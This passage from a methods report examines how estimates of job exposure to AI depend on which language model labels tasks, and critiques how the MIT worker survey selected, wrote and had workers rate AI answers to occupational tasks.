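Henseke and colleagues ran every later analysis nine times, once with each model's scores. They combined the nine estimates using a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data. It adds the average sampling variance of the nine analyses to the variance between the nine estimates, slightly enlarged. Disagreement between models therefore widens the final margin of error.

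For pay, it hardly mattered which model did the rating. Henseke and colleagues compared jobs a quarter and three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, using records of 279,709 employees. After 2022, relative pay in the more exposed jobs was about 2% lower than in 2022. All nine models gave a figure between 1.8% and 2.2%, and their disagreement made up only about a twentieth of the combined variance. (The pay gap had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, so the authors do not attribute the fall to AI.)

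Labels from all nine models at first showed that new job postings had shifted away from exposed occupations after 2022. Henseke and colleagues then allowed for a separate trend in occupations that people can do from home. With that change, labels from seven models gave a significant positive association and labels from two gave a small negative one. The combined estimate was +0.094 with a standard error of 0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 98% of the variance came from disagreement between models. Without that disagreement, the standard error would have been about 0.01. A researcher who used one model could easily have published a precise result without knowing that another model's labels would have contradicted it.

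The two analyses differ because exposure and the scope for home working correlate at 0.82 across occupations, so home working accounts for about two thirds of the variation in exposure. Once the analysis removes that part, most of what remains is variation on which the models disagree. Even when two models' overall rankings correlate at 0.8 or 0.9, a study's conclusion may change if one model is replaced by the other.

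### Context, calibration and prompt

The count of exposed workers depends on more than the choice of model. Mouchel and colleagues had seven smaller models, all with freely available weights, label the O*NET tasks under a rubric updated for 2026. In some versions, the models also received news and research passages about the task, facts about the working conditions, and instructions to split the task into parts and find the most time-consuming one. The researchers either averaged the seven models equally or calibrated them by weighting the models to fit Anthropic's records of Claude use. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

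| | Equal weights | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| With context | 39.0 | 30.1 |

With equal weights, adding context removes 30 million workers from the exposed group. The evidence is mixed on whether this reflects better judgement. Context raised the correlation with Claude use across occupations from 0.602 to 0.662, but it made the models slightly worse at ranking individual tasks with recorded use above those without it, and at separating physical from non-physical work.

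The lower count after calibration is less reassuring. Most tasks have no recorded Claude use, so the fitting procedure favours whichever model gives the lowest scores, and this lowers the count. Qwen3 30B-A3B, which gave the lowest scores, received just over half of the total weight.

Whether the newer models' labels show more or less exposure than GPT-4's depends on how much credit is given for software that has not been built. With context, six of the seven models labelled more tasks E1 than GPT-4 had, but all seven used E2 and E3 far less, for 12% to 24% of tasks compared with GPT-4's 41%. If E2 and E3 get no credit, 8.6 million workers are exposed under the calibrated index with context and 5.5 million under GPT-4's labels. If they get full credit, the figures are 45.0 million and 74.1 million. In either case, some of the difference comes from the change of rubric.

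Ledingham and colleagues examined the prompt more closely before scoring 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job adverts. Their scale runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a task's content current AI could perform, not how much time it would save. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 5,623 tasks under eleven variants of a trial prompt, and compared the changes in scores with those from simply rerunning the original. Removing the numeric bands, which tie ranges of scores to descriptions, changed the scores 27 times as much as the rerun did and lowered them by 13% on average. Removing the instruction to reason first changed them 12 times as much as the rerun. Giving the model a persona made almost no difference.

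A 13% shift matters when someone converts the scores into money. Ledingham and colleagues multiply exposure by salaries and estimate that £7.5 billion of work is technically exposed, about 36% of the pay bill they cover. They say this is not a forecast of savings. If all scores were 13% lower, the total would drop by about £1 billion.

### Averages, probabilities and ranges

**Averaging several models** is the most popular remedy. Ledingham and colleagues used eight, partly to dilute the habits of any one model and partly because a company may withdraw or alter its model without notice. Six of their eight have open weights, so others can rerun them. The statistical case is good as far as ranking goes. If one rating has reliability r, and the models are equally reliable and interchangeable, the average of k ratings has reliability

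kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Henseke and colleagues put r at 0.75 for a single model, which gives 0.90 for three models and 0.96 for nine. Most of the gain comes from the first few models.

Averaging does much less to make the level of the scores reliable. If one model gives low scores and another gives high ones, their mean falls in between, and a different pair would give a different mean. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of other choices, such as where the tasks come from. Ledingham and colleagues' average score for economists is 0.39 with tasks from Civil Service adverts, 0.53 with O*NET's tasks and 0.61 with those of the international classification of occupations.

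**Asking for probabilities** gives finer scores and avoids forcing a model to choose one label for a task that falls between two. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, probabilities distinguished British workers who reported using AI from those who did not somewhat better than the original rubric did, with an AUC of 0.714 against 0.685. But a probability of 0.6 means little until someone checks that about 60% of such tasks meet the time-saving threshold, and none of these studies timed anyone. Models also disagreed widely when giving probabilities, with the share of British jobs scored above 0.5 ranging from 0.1% to 38% across the nine models.

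Yin and colleagues recommend **reporting a range**, which is the most honest of the three options for headline counts. It shows readers that the pay result holds for every model and that the result for job adverts doesn't. The range is not a confidence interval, because Henseke and colleagues chose their models for variety rather than sampling them from a population, and a tenth model could fall outside it. Policymakers may find "between 0.1% and 38%" of limited use, but they are better off knowing the range than trusting one number from the middle.

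Henseke and colleagues avoid the problem of level by using percentile ranks in their main analyses. For screening, a researcher could likewise keep the top 40% of tasks on each model's list. In the invented example above, both models would pass the same two tasks. But this fixes the share of suitable work in advance, so the researcher can no longer use the screen to estimate that share.

Researchers who replace the labelling model can at least score a sample of tasks with both the old model and the new one. Ledingham and colleagues did this with 93,000 tasks and earlier versions of two of their models. Without such an overlap, a change in the labeller is easy to mistake for a change in AI.

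### Errors that the models share

None of these remedies can detect a mistake that every model makes. Henseke and colleagues set this out in an equation. For a given piece of work, model r's rating is

rating(r) = true exposure + b + δ(r) + u(r)

where b is an error common to all models, δ(r) is a systematic leaning of model r or its family, and u(r) is particular to that model and that piece of work. Averaging shrinks δ and u. It leaves b exactly as it was, and comparing the models can't reveal it, because b cancels out of every difference between them. The reliability of 0.96 therefore describes how well the average reproduces true exposure plus b.

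There are good reasons to suspect that b isn't zero. The models' shared training text probably includes years of articles about which jobs AI will affect, many of them based on the 2023 scores. Models from different developers can also be closely related. The seven that Mouchel and colleagues used come from six developers, but three of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen models.

Comparison with human labels gives the models' ratings a little support. Henseke and colleagues' index correlates at 0.758 with the human labels of Eloundou and colleagues and at 0.753 with GPT-4's, so it agrees with people's labels about as well as with a model's. But the human annotators were guessing too. Records of what people ask Claude to do are better evidence, and activities that the nine models rate as more exposed account for more conversations. This supports the models' ranking of activities, at least among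 Claude's users. It is weak evidence for the level of exposure, because people may use AI for a task without saving a quarter of the time, or never try it on a task where it would save that much. *Who Uses AI?* found that usage measures also depend on which platform supplies the data, and Northwestern University reports that this choice can shift employment estimates by 42% to 93%.

Labels can look wrong even when every model agrees on them. Mouchel and colleagues found 46 tasks that all seven of their models labelled E0 even though people were using Claude for them. Many such tasks involve some drafting or record-keeping but consist mostly of other work, so it may be true that AI would not halve the total time, as the labels imply. Researchers could check by timing workers with and without the AI, since agreement among the models isn't enough to show that the labels are correct.

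## How the MIT worker survey chose and wrote its tasks

Workers in the MIT survey judge actual AI answers to tasks that GPT-4 selected from the O*NET list and GPT-5 turned into concrete assignments. Mertens and colleagues print the prompts for both steps, so a reader can trace how a task on the list became the assignment a worker saw.

| Stage | O*NET tasks | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Full list (O*NET 29.2) | 18,786 | 100% |
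| GPT-4 expects a time saving of more than 10% | 11,768 | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 produces enough valid examples | 11,536 | 61.4% |
| Workers have rated answers (July 2026 version) | 6,648 | 35.4% |

The last row is much lower because the survey was still running. The 6,648 tasks have 12,078 instances. Workers pick a task from a list for their occupation, so which tasks have results so far depends partly on their preferences. It also depends on how easy it is to recruit people from each occupation. The paper says it is plausible that occupations that are hard to survey are also hard to automate, in which case the current success rates are too high.

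### GPT-4's screen

For each task, GPT-4 estimated how much time a text-only language model would save and chose one of five bands:

| Time saved | What kind of task belongs here | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Mostly physical or in-person work, or know-how that is hard to put into words | Surgery, hands-on equipment repair |
| Over 10%, up to 25% | The model helps with minor parts, such as documentation | Scientific experiments, with help writing up the protocol |
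| Over 25%, up to 50% | Substantial text work, but human expertise remains essential | First drafts of reports that an expert must finish |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | Mostly writing or code, which the worker checks and refines | Standard documentation, code for common functions |
| Over 75% | The worker gives instructions and final approval | Drafting emails, summarising documents |

Every task above the lowest band passed, so a task on which AI might save an eighth of the time counts the same as one that AI might do almost alone.

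Most of the prompt's assumptions match the rubric of "GPTs are GPTs", including an average worker with a laptop, a model with no information from the past year and a requirement of equal quality. The main difference is that the imagined model can take in 128,000 tokens (very roughly 100,000 words) instead of about 2,000 words. The time saving applies to the whole task, from planning to delivery.

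Two of the assumptions are odd. The prompt includes technology that companies could plausibly sell within the next 12 to 24 months, so each label is partly a forecast, and GPT-4 is an old model to use for forecasting. The imagined worker also has no physical tools beyond the laptop and its accessories. Taken literally, this means a mechanic has to repair an engine without a spanner, and it is unclear what a time saving would mean in that case. The limit on tools probably did little harm, since GPT-4 would have put most such repairs in the lowest band anyway.

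GPT-4 also rated each task for a language model connected to other software and for one that handles images and sound. Mertens and colleagues ignored both ratings when selecting tasks. A task that AI can help with only by processing photographs therefore fails the screen, which is reasonable because every answer in the survey is text.

The MIT researchers set the threshold for time saved at 10%, far below the 50% used in "GPTs are GPTs", to include a wider range of tasks where they thought automation would matter economically. With a threshold this low, a task can pass even when nearly all of it is physical, as long as it involves some paperwork. For a task that takes an hour, GPT-4 also has to distinguish a five-minute saving from a seven-minute one using a one-sentence description of the work, so tasks near the threshold could easily have been classified differently. Newer models often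 disagree about exposure even when given the same rubric, so another model would probably have chosen a noticeably different set of tasks.

### From a task statement to Table 12

One task that passed, from the O*NET list for waiters, is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." The description doesn't include a restaurant, a menu or a tax rate, so GPT-5 had to invent them.

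GPT-5 wrote six instances for each task. Mertens and colleagues prompted it to describe a single realistic situation in each instance. The situation had to test an experienced worker, suit the level of education usual for the job, and not read like an exam question. They limited each instance to 150 words so that raters would not have too much to read, and told GPT-5 to include calculations or code only where the task needed them.

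GPT-5 wrote an instance for the waiter in which the restaurant's till has just stopped working and Table 12, a party of five, needs three handwritten bills at 5:45 p.m. The tax is 8% on food and 10% on alcohol, and starters are half price before 6 p.m. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari. The manager has cancelled the charge for some nachos, and one guest has a $15 gift card. A worker estimated that the task would take a person five minutes.

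GPT-5 then checked its own work with three filters:

- **Text only.** Could a model that produces only text complete the assignment? Drafting an email passes, but sending it does not. The waiter's bills pass if one accepts typed bills in place of handwritten ones.
- **Complete information.** Does the assignment refer to anything that is missing and that the model would need? Facts that a model could know from training or find online do not count as missing. The Table 12 instance includes all the prices and tax rates, so nothing is missing.
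- **Coverage.** How much of the O*NET task does the assignment represent? GPT-5 chose from six ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%. In the prompt's examples, writing a procedure for helping clients to eat covers at most 10% of a home health aide's task of actually helping them, while drafting a software manual covers at least 90% of a technical writer's task.

If an instance failed, GPT-5 wrote another, for up to ten rounds per task. Mertens and colleagues dropped 232 tasks that still lacked enough valid instances. The remaining 11,536 tasks had six instances each, for a total of 69,216 instances.

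Surprisingly, only 2% of the screened tasks failed at this stage. For the coverage filter, GPT-5 was instructed to mark an assignment down heavily if it covered only the planning or writing side of physical work, and the 10% screen must have let through many tasks of that kind. Perhaps the filter accepted low coverage. Mertens and colleagues say an instance had to represent a "meaningful portion" of the task, but they do not report which of the six ranges qualified.

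Repeated attempts also make a filter more lenient than it looks. If GPT-5 wrongly passes one bad instance in ten, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of ten bad instances is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A task that has no good text version could therefore end up with instances that passed only by chance.

As a last check before rating any answers, each worker had to confirm that they understood the instance and that it was realistic and representative of the O*NET task. If they said no, the survey removed the instance for everyone and showed them another. Each task had six instances but needed ratings for only two, and no task ran out of instances.

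Workers who accepted an instance then saw answers from five models. In one answer about Table 12, the model halved the price of the calamari for happy hour but charged $6 on each of two bills instead of splitting it, which overcharged the guests by $6.48 with tax. The worker noticed that this answer contained factual errors. Another model charged $3 on each bill and got all three totals right.

This is a decent test of whether a model can follow fiddly instructions and add up, but a less convincing test of whether AI can help a waiter with bills. On a normal evening the till does the sums, so a language model would save little or no time. GPT-5 had to write a broken till into the task to leave any arithmetic for the model to do. Even then, the waiter would have to find out who shared the calamari, type everything in and copy the answer out by hand, for a job that takes five minutes. The instance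 is realistic, since tills do fail, but the check it passed did not cover how often they fail.

### Tasks that nobody tested

GPT-4 rejected 7,018 tasks, and no worker saw an AI answer to any of them, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many of them AI could have helped with. Most of the rejections are probably correct, since a text-only model can't clear a table or stitch a wound. The doubtful ones are likely to be tasks that sound physical or social in their O*NET statements but involve more reading and writing than those statements suggest.

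Mertens and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4's labels. A fairly cheap check would be to show experienced workers a random sample of rejected tasks from their own occupations and ask how much time a language model would save. If the workers agreed with all 300 rejections in a sample, they would very likely dispute less than about 1% of all rejections. Workers can misjudge AI too, but any disagreement would at least identify labels to recheck.

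The survey doesn't verify the labels of the tasks that passed, either. Workers estimated how long the task takes a person, but nobody timed them doing it with and without AI. A high rating for the Table 12 bills is evidence that the model got the bills right, but not that using it would have saved a waiter 10% of the time.

The paper also doesn't give success rates by band, although GPT-4 assigned every task to one. These rates would not necessarily rise steadily with the expected time saving, because the bands describe the whole task, while workers rate only the part that GPT-5 turned into text. An AI might write an excellent safety checklist for a task that is 85% lifting and carrying, but do worse on a difficult report where it could in principle save half the time. Success rates by band would show whether the 60% acceptance share depends heavily on small written parts of mostly physical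 tasks.

If the tasks still waiting for ratings turn out like those workers have already rated, and AI would fail every task excluded from the survey pool, the 60% acceptance share would correspond to roughly 37% of all O*NET tasks (0.60 × 0.614). If AI could do a tenth of the excluded tasks, the figure would be about 41%. Both figures are inflated in one respect, because they count an acceptable answer to one part of a task as success at the whole task.

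Mertens and colleagues write that "we do not claim rapid automation potential across all human work", and they restrict their conclusions to text-centred tasks where a language model could plausibly save time. The 60% is therefore not a share of the economy. The screen is still uncertain, because GPT-4's labels were used to identify the tasks where a model could plausibly save time.

The survey's tasks can at best be representative of those that passed GPT-4's screening, a limit that summaries can easily omit. An article from MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes them as "representative, real-world workplace tasks". It mentions that the tasks are text-based, but a reader could still easily take the phrase to mean work in general.

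### Work that fits into 150 words

The limit of 150 words per assignment affects some kinds of work much more than others. A restaurant bill or a request for a weekend hotel roster fits easily, but a forty-page contract does not. An assignment about a contract has to summarise the relevant clauses, and whoever writes the summary has already done part of a lawyer's work by deciding which clauses are relevant.

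A similar problem arises when a task depends on records. One instance in the survey, which a worker estimated would take four hours, asks for a presentation on the progress of a software project. The project-tracking software shows the work as 65% complete, the finance department has it at 58%, and the presentation must explain the difference. A project manager would check both sets of records. The prompt contains neither, so a model can only offer a plausible reason. GPT-5 nevertheless passed the instance as having complete information.

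The survey's prompts also leave out conversation. The O*NET task "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class" became a request to outline how a tutor would run a 30-minute video call about a poetry essay. A good outline is useful, but much of tutoring is noticing what the student has misunderstood and changing course. For another task, "Train people in computer system use", the model had to design the training session, whereas a worker would also have to give it. In both cases the model plans work that someone else must carry out, a kind of substitution the coverage filter was supposed to mark down.

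Mertens and colleagues told the models to answer in at most 700 words, again to keep the reading manageable. This seems ample for the bills but is tight for an instance about a nine-month training programme for future managers, which requires selection criteria, a curriculum, a plan for measuring results and more. A worker estimated that the assignment would take a person a week. Few people would spend a week on a 700-word document, so either the estimate includes meetings and research that the model skipped, or the model wrote a sketch of what the person would have produced.

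Mertens and colleagues reply that the limit rarely mattered, since 84% of the answers were shorter than 600 words. This is some evidence that models weren't constantly running out of room. But the prompt also told them to write less than 700 words if they could. A model following that instruction would keep its answer short from the start, so the lengths don't show how much it would have written without the limit.

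A longer limit on replies could raise or lower the ratings, because it would let a strong model add useful detail but also give every model more opportunities to make a mistake. The short assignments more clearly make the work easier, because someone has already collected the facts and left out the irrelevant ones. But the survey rates only a single text reply, so it misses some of what newer systems do well, such as opening files and running software.

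The authors defend the short format mainly by pointing to the workers' realism check, though they say that it only partly solves the problem and that some aspects of work are "excluded by construction". The check is a strength of the survey because it lets someone who knows the job reject an assignment that makes no sense. But rejecting individual instances can't restore the kinds of work that the format rules out. If all six instances for a task require a plan, a worker who rejects one can only replace it with another that also requires a plan.

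The paper doesn't report how often workers rejected an instance, which makes the check hard to evaluate. A low rate could mean that GPT-5 wrote good assignments, or that paid participants accepted poor ones to finish the survey sooner, since rejecting an instance meant reading another.

### Why repair work scores higher than legal work

In the July 2026 version, workers accepted 69.0% of the answers for installation, maintenance and repair, but only 49.8% for legal work. Taken as a ranking of occupations, this would mean that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers, which is absurd. The full results by job family (O*NET's broad groups of occupations) in the March version, with 17,205 ratings, have the same pattern. These were the five highest and the five lowest:

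| Job family | Ratings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 120 | 72.5% |
| Construction and extraction | 210 | 71.0% |
| Transportation and material moving | 245 | 70.6% |
| Personal care and service | 485 | 68.9% |
| Production | 185 | 68.6% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1,035 | 55.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 52.8% |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% |
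| Life, physical and social science | 595 | 51.8% |
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% |

The survey keeps only the text parts of each job. A technician who replaces a compressor might also write a service report and explain the fault to the customer. The survey can include writing the report, but not replacing the compressor. Most of a lawyer's work is text, so the survey keeps far more of it, including the difficult parts.

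Suppose a mechanic and a lawyer each have 20 tasks. Four of the mechanic's tasks pass the screen, and AI succeeds on 69.0% of those, or about 14% of all 20. Eighteen of the lawyer's tasks pass, and AI succeeds on 49.8% of those, or about 45% of all 20. By this measure, the lawyer's job is over three times as exposed to AI, even though AI has a lower success rate on the lawyer's tasks that passed the screen.

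The waiter's job has the same problem. O*NET OnLine's *Waiters and Waitresses* gives preparing bills and clearing away dishes importance scores of 93 out of 100, and taking orders 94. A model that prepares every bill correctly has done only one of these tasks, and it can't clear away dishes.

GPT-5's instructions for writing instances probably widen the gap between job families. They call for shorter "straightforward vocational tasks" where possible, plain language for manual jobs, and no scientific detail that such jobs don't normally need. This makes the assignments more realistic, but it also means that a repairer's assignment is likely to have fewer requirements than a lawyer's, and so fewer ways for an answer to fail. Standards may also differ between fields. For example, a lawyer might reject a letter over one wrong citation, while a repairer might forgive a clumsy sentence in a service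 report. The survey can't separate strict grading from difficult tasks, because workers rate only answers from their own occupation.

The exact percentages also need some caution. Each worker rated five answers, so the March figure for installation and repair came from only about 24 sets of ratings and the legal figure from about 50. As more data arrived, the gap between the two shrank from 25.7 percentage points to 19.2. The most extreme results in small groups often move towards the middle in this way.

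Two members of the MIT team later tested how stable such averages are. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) took a subset of 4,501 ratings, randomly split the workers in each group in half, compared the halves' average ratings and adjusted for the smaller samples. Reliability was 0.731 for job families but only 0.093 for single occupations. Different workers would therefore probably produce a similar broad ordering of job families, but a ranking of occupations from this subset would be almost entirely noise.

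The full survey has more ratings per occupation, but still too few for reliable averages. If five times as many ratings came from the same mix of workers and tasks, the standard formula for averaging would raise the reliability from 0.093 to about 0.34. Lyu and Thompson found that differences between job families accounted for just 2.7% of the variation in ratings. Good and bad answers were common in every family, so knowing the family reveals little about a particular answer.

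## How workers rated AI answers in the MIT survey

The raters in the MIT survey came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Mertens and colleagues accepted participants who lived in the United States, had an approval rating of at least 75% on the platform and reported at least six months' work in the occupation. The experience rule excluded 13.7% of those who tried to take part. Six months is long enough to learn a waiter's job well, but not a lawyer's.

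After choosing a task and accepting an instance of it as realistic, each worker read answers from five models. Workers gave each answer an overall score and rated qualities such as relevance, tone and factual accuracy. At the end they said whether they had enough information and context to judge, and the researchers excluded anyone who said no. The researchers did not tell workers that AI had written the answers. When Lyu and Thompson later gave the questionnaire to AI judges, their prompt presented each answer as the work of "a colleague".

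### The nine points

For the overall score, workers answered the question "how would a manager view this response?" on this scale:

| Score | Usefulness | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not useful | Complete rework, starting again from scratch |
| 2 | Not useful | Extensive rework |
| 3 | Not useful | Substantial rework |
| 4 | Useful with edits | Major edits |
| 5 | Useful with edits | Moderate edits |
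| 6 | Useful with edits | Minor edits |
| 7 | Useful as is | No edits to be minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Useful as is | No edits to be of average quality |
| 9 | Useful as is | No edits to be of superior quality |

Some neighbouring points are hard to tell apart. One person's "extensive" rework could easily be another's "substantial" rework.

The scale also changes at 7, from measuring how much editing an answer needs to measuring how it compares with an average person's work. By the scale's wording, an excellent report with one wrong date needs a minor edit, so it gets a 6 and counts as a failure, while a dull report with no mistakes gets a 7 and counts as a success. Some raters may have given the excellent report a 9 anyway, since the date would take seconds to fix.

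The mean score was 6.92, with a standard deviation of 1.94. Workers gave 27.0% of answers a 9, 22.7% an 8 and 10.3% a 7. The most common score, 9, meant that the answer was better than an average worker's. That rating may be accurate, because many of the assignments are short pieces of writing, which language models do well, but the raters may also have been generous.

### Why 43% of the data was replaced

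The survey contained four attention checks. Mertens and colleagues excluded the 11.6% of participants who failed more than one. They kept those who failed exactly one, and this group supplied about 41% of the final ratings. The researchers also removed people who gave nearly the same score to every answer, made implausible estimates of how long the task takes, spent very little time on the pages or contradicted themselves. In total, they discarded about 43% of the initial data and collected replacements.

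It is reassuring that the researchers discarded so much, but the figure also suggests that many of the original responses were poor, and some poor ones must have passed the checks. Suppose 45% of the original responses were careless, and the checks caught 90% of those while wrongly removing 5% of the careful ones. The researchers would then have discarded about 43% of all responses, and about 8% of those they kept would still be careless.

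The rule against repetitive scores may also have removed honest ratings, because someone who clicks 8 five times to finish quickly looks much like someone who read five good answers and gave each an 8. If the rule removed many honest raters who gave high scores, the final data understates how often all five answers were good. It could also have removed people who honestly thought all five were bad. Mertens and colleagues don't report how many responses each rule removed or what scores those responses contained.

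### One rating for each answer

Each answer in the survey was rated by only one worker. If a project manager gives a presentation a 5, there is no way to tell whether most project managers would agree or whether this one is unusually strict. Without a second rating of the same answer, neither percentage agreement nor Cohen's kappa can be calculated.

Differences in how strictly workers rate have little effect on the overall acceptance share of 60%, because strict and lenient raters largely cancel out among about 12,000 workers. Even if every worker gave the same verdict on all five answers, the margin of error would be under one percentage point. But averaging can't remove a bias that most raters share, and it helps much less with individual tasks and occupations, which have few raters each.

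Lyu and Thompson's reliability figures for these smaller averages come from a split-half method. They randomly divided the workers in each of 237 occupations into two groups, averaged each group's scores and correlated the two sets of averages. The median correlation over 200 random divisions was 0.049.

Each half contains only half the raters, so this figure understates the reliability of the full average. The **Spearman–Brown formula** corrects for that. If r is the correlation between the halves, the estimated reliability of the full average is

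2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.049) / (1 + 0.049) ≈ 0.093

This is the earlier formula for averaging several models, with two ratings instead of k. The same procedure gave 0.065 for single O\*NET tasks and 0.731 for job families.

The estimates include differences between the assignments as well as between the workers, so the low figures don't prove that workers disagree about quality. Each worker rated answers to one instance, so dividing the workers also divides the instances. One half of the data on civil engineers might consist of one engineer's scores for answers about inspecting a bridge, and the other half of another engineer's scores for answers about drainage. If the averages differ, one engineer may be stricter, one assignment may be harder, or better models may have answered one of them.

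Reliability also depends on how much AI's performance differs between occupations. If AI were equally good at the work of every occupation, the correlation between the halves would be about zero however carefully people rated. The figure of 0.093 therefore can't show how much of the low reliability comes from the raters.

Having a second worker from the same occupation score the same five answers for one instance in twenty would be a fairly cheap way to separate these explanations. About 600 extra participants would provide second ratings for some 3,000 answers. Researchers could then calculate kappa to measure how much two people with the same job disagree about the same text.

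### How much depends on the answering model

Lyu and Thompson also calculated how much of the variation in scores is associated with the task, the occupation, the job family and the model that wrote the answer. The shares overlap, so they can't be added up. Any grouping also accounts for some variation by chance, especially when there are many small groups. The last column below gives the share expected from randomly sorting 4,501 independent ratings into the same number of groups.

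| Grouping | Groups | Share of variance | Expected from random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 515 | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| Occupation | 307 | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| Job family | 22 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Answering model | 47 | 5.8% | 1.0% |

The true figures for random grouping are probably higher for tasks and occupations, because each rater's five scores tend to be similar. Most tasks have only about two raters, so much of the 22.7% may come from differences between raters.

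The answering model accounts for 5.8% of the variation in scores, which means that the models' average scores typically differ from the overall mean by only about half a point. That share may seem low for models that range from small ones that run on a laptop, such as Gemma 3 1B, to GPT-5. The rest of the variation isn't all rating error, since a weak model can still write an acceptable email and a strong one can fail at a complicated budget. It includes differences between assignments, between answers from the same model and between raters, which the survey can't separate.

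Workers accepted answers from better models more often, even though they didn't know which model had written each answer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that workers accepted about 64% of large models' answers to a three-hour task and 56% of small models' answers. Models from 2025 had a similar advantage over older ones. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real differences in quality. It does not show that workers set the right threshold for an acceptable answer, since a uniformly generous group would favour the better models just as clearly.

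### Guessing what a manager would think

Asking about a manager is useful because it directs workers towards workplace standards and away from their own taste in writing. However, workers have to guess the manager's view, and some may never have managed anyone. A worker whose manager has accepted sloppy reports for years will guess differently from one with a fussy manager, even if they agree about the report itself.

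For some tasks, a manager is also the wrong person to ask about. The waiter's bills go to the restaurant's guests, who would be the first to complain if they were charged double for calamari. A tutoring plan succeeds if the student learns, and the tutor's manager may never find out whether that happened.

The main safeguard is the experience requirement, since people who have done a job usually have some idea of what their managers accept. The question about having enough context should also remove some of the raters who felt they were guessing. Neither safeguard confirms that the workers guessed correctly, but the researchers could check this by asking real managers to score a sample of the same answers.

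### Average quality without a human example

A rater has to compare the answer with the work of an average person in the job to give it an 8 or a 9, but the survey includes no human answers. Raters must rely on memory, and the work they remember probably came from colleagues who had more time and knew the firm. They may instead compare the five answers with one another, and a mediocre answer could then get an 8 because the other four were much worse.

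*GDPval* avoids this by showing experts a professional's work next to the AI's. More simply, the MIT team could have included an unlabelled human answer in some of the sets of five. This would also have provided a baseline for the 60%. By this measure, the models would be nearly as good as people if workers accepted 65% of human answers to the same assignments, but far behind if they accepted 95%.

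Hiding the source of the answers prevents some biases, such as marking an answer down because a machine wrote it. But the models' prompt required a clear structure with headings, lists or numbering, and by late 2025 many office workers had seen plenty of text in that style. Five such answers in a row may have revealed that a machine wrote them. Mertens and colleagues don't report asking participants who they thought had written the answers. Raters who guessed correctly might have been harsher because they worried about their jobs, or more lenient because they expected little of a chatbot.

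### Mistakes in polished text

Checking an answer can take much longer than reading it. In one instance from the survey, the model has to write a weekend rota for a 150-room hotel using no more than 760 staff hours. Mertens and colleagues print a bad answer and a good one. In the bad answer, the model claims to stay within the limit but gives no total. The claim is correct, since the shifts add up to about 402 hours. In the good answer, the model gives a total of 514 hours, which is also correct. A rater can confirm either claim only by adding up dozens of shifts. A rater who didn't do this would have been just as pleased with the good answer if its total had been wrong.

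Omissions are also easy to miss. The instance about training staff to use a new computer system calls for a session that provides a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The answer that Mertens and colleagues present as good is well organised, with a timed agenda and a plan for people who get locked out of their accounts. But it only says that the trainer should send links to the guide and the quiz, so whoever used it would still have to write both. Arguably the assignment asked only for a plan, but then it is unclear what "useful as is" means here.

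Lyu and Thompson found a hint that workers' preferences follow the surface wording of an answer. They trained a simple statistical program to predict scores from the words in an answer, without showing it the assignment or the occupation. When a worker had given two answers to the same instance different scores, the program picked the preferred one 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the workers' preferences can therefore be reproduced without checking whether an answer is right. This doesn't prove that the workers rated superficially, because thorough answers contain different words from thin ones, and the program may partly have learned to recognise particular models.

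To keep workers from missing mistakes, the researchers recruit people who know the work, ask them separately about factual accuracy and remove those who rush. This sometimes works, as when the worker who rated the restaurant bills noted factual errors in one answer. Nobody has measured how often it fails. The researchers could find out by taking task instances that have a single correct result, calculating that result themselves and counting how many wrong answers workers accepted. Missed mistakes make the share of accepted answers too high, although raters who see mistakes that aren't there lower it.

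### Participants who use AI

People paid to rate answers have a reason to finish quickly, and a chatbot can help them do so. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts and estimated that about a third used a language model (*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 2025). In a second experiment, directly asking workers not to use a language model and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Only 11 of the 31 workers whose behaviour strongly suggested AI use admitted it.

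In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers online. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI-written answers in their data. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. AI-generated answers also appear in specialist samples. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes them in two surveys on Prolific.

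However, writing a summary is the kind of task people give to a chatbot, while MIT participants mostly had to pick numbers. AI use seems to be uncommon in online research generally. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that few submissions involve it, though researchers routinely approve those that do. Software that detects AI-written text would not help the MIT team much, since a 7 copied from a chatbot looks the same as a worker's own 7.

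AI use also depends heavily on the survey platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 participants in total and found AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The MIT team chose its platform well in this respect. But Xu and Malkin also found that measures against AI use did not necessarily improve the data, perhaps because some people who can't use a chatbot answer carelessly instead.

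If some MIT participants pasted the answers into a chatbot and copied its scores, the acceptance share is probably too low, because most of the AI judges that Lyu and Thompson tested were stricter than the workers.

### Automated respondents

A bigger worry is software that fills in a whole survey by itself. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes such an agent, which was run through 6,000 trials of standard quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. It passed 99.8% of them. Attention checks like the four in the MIT survey therefore offer little protection against a well-made agent, though they still catch people who aren't reading.

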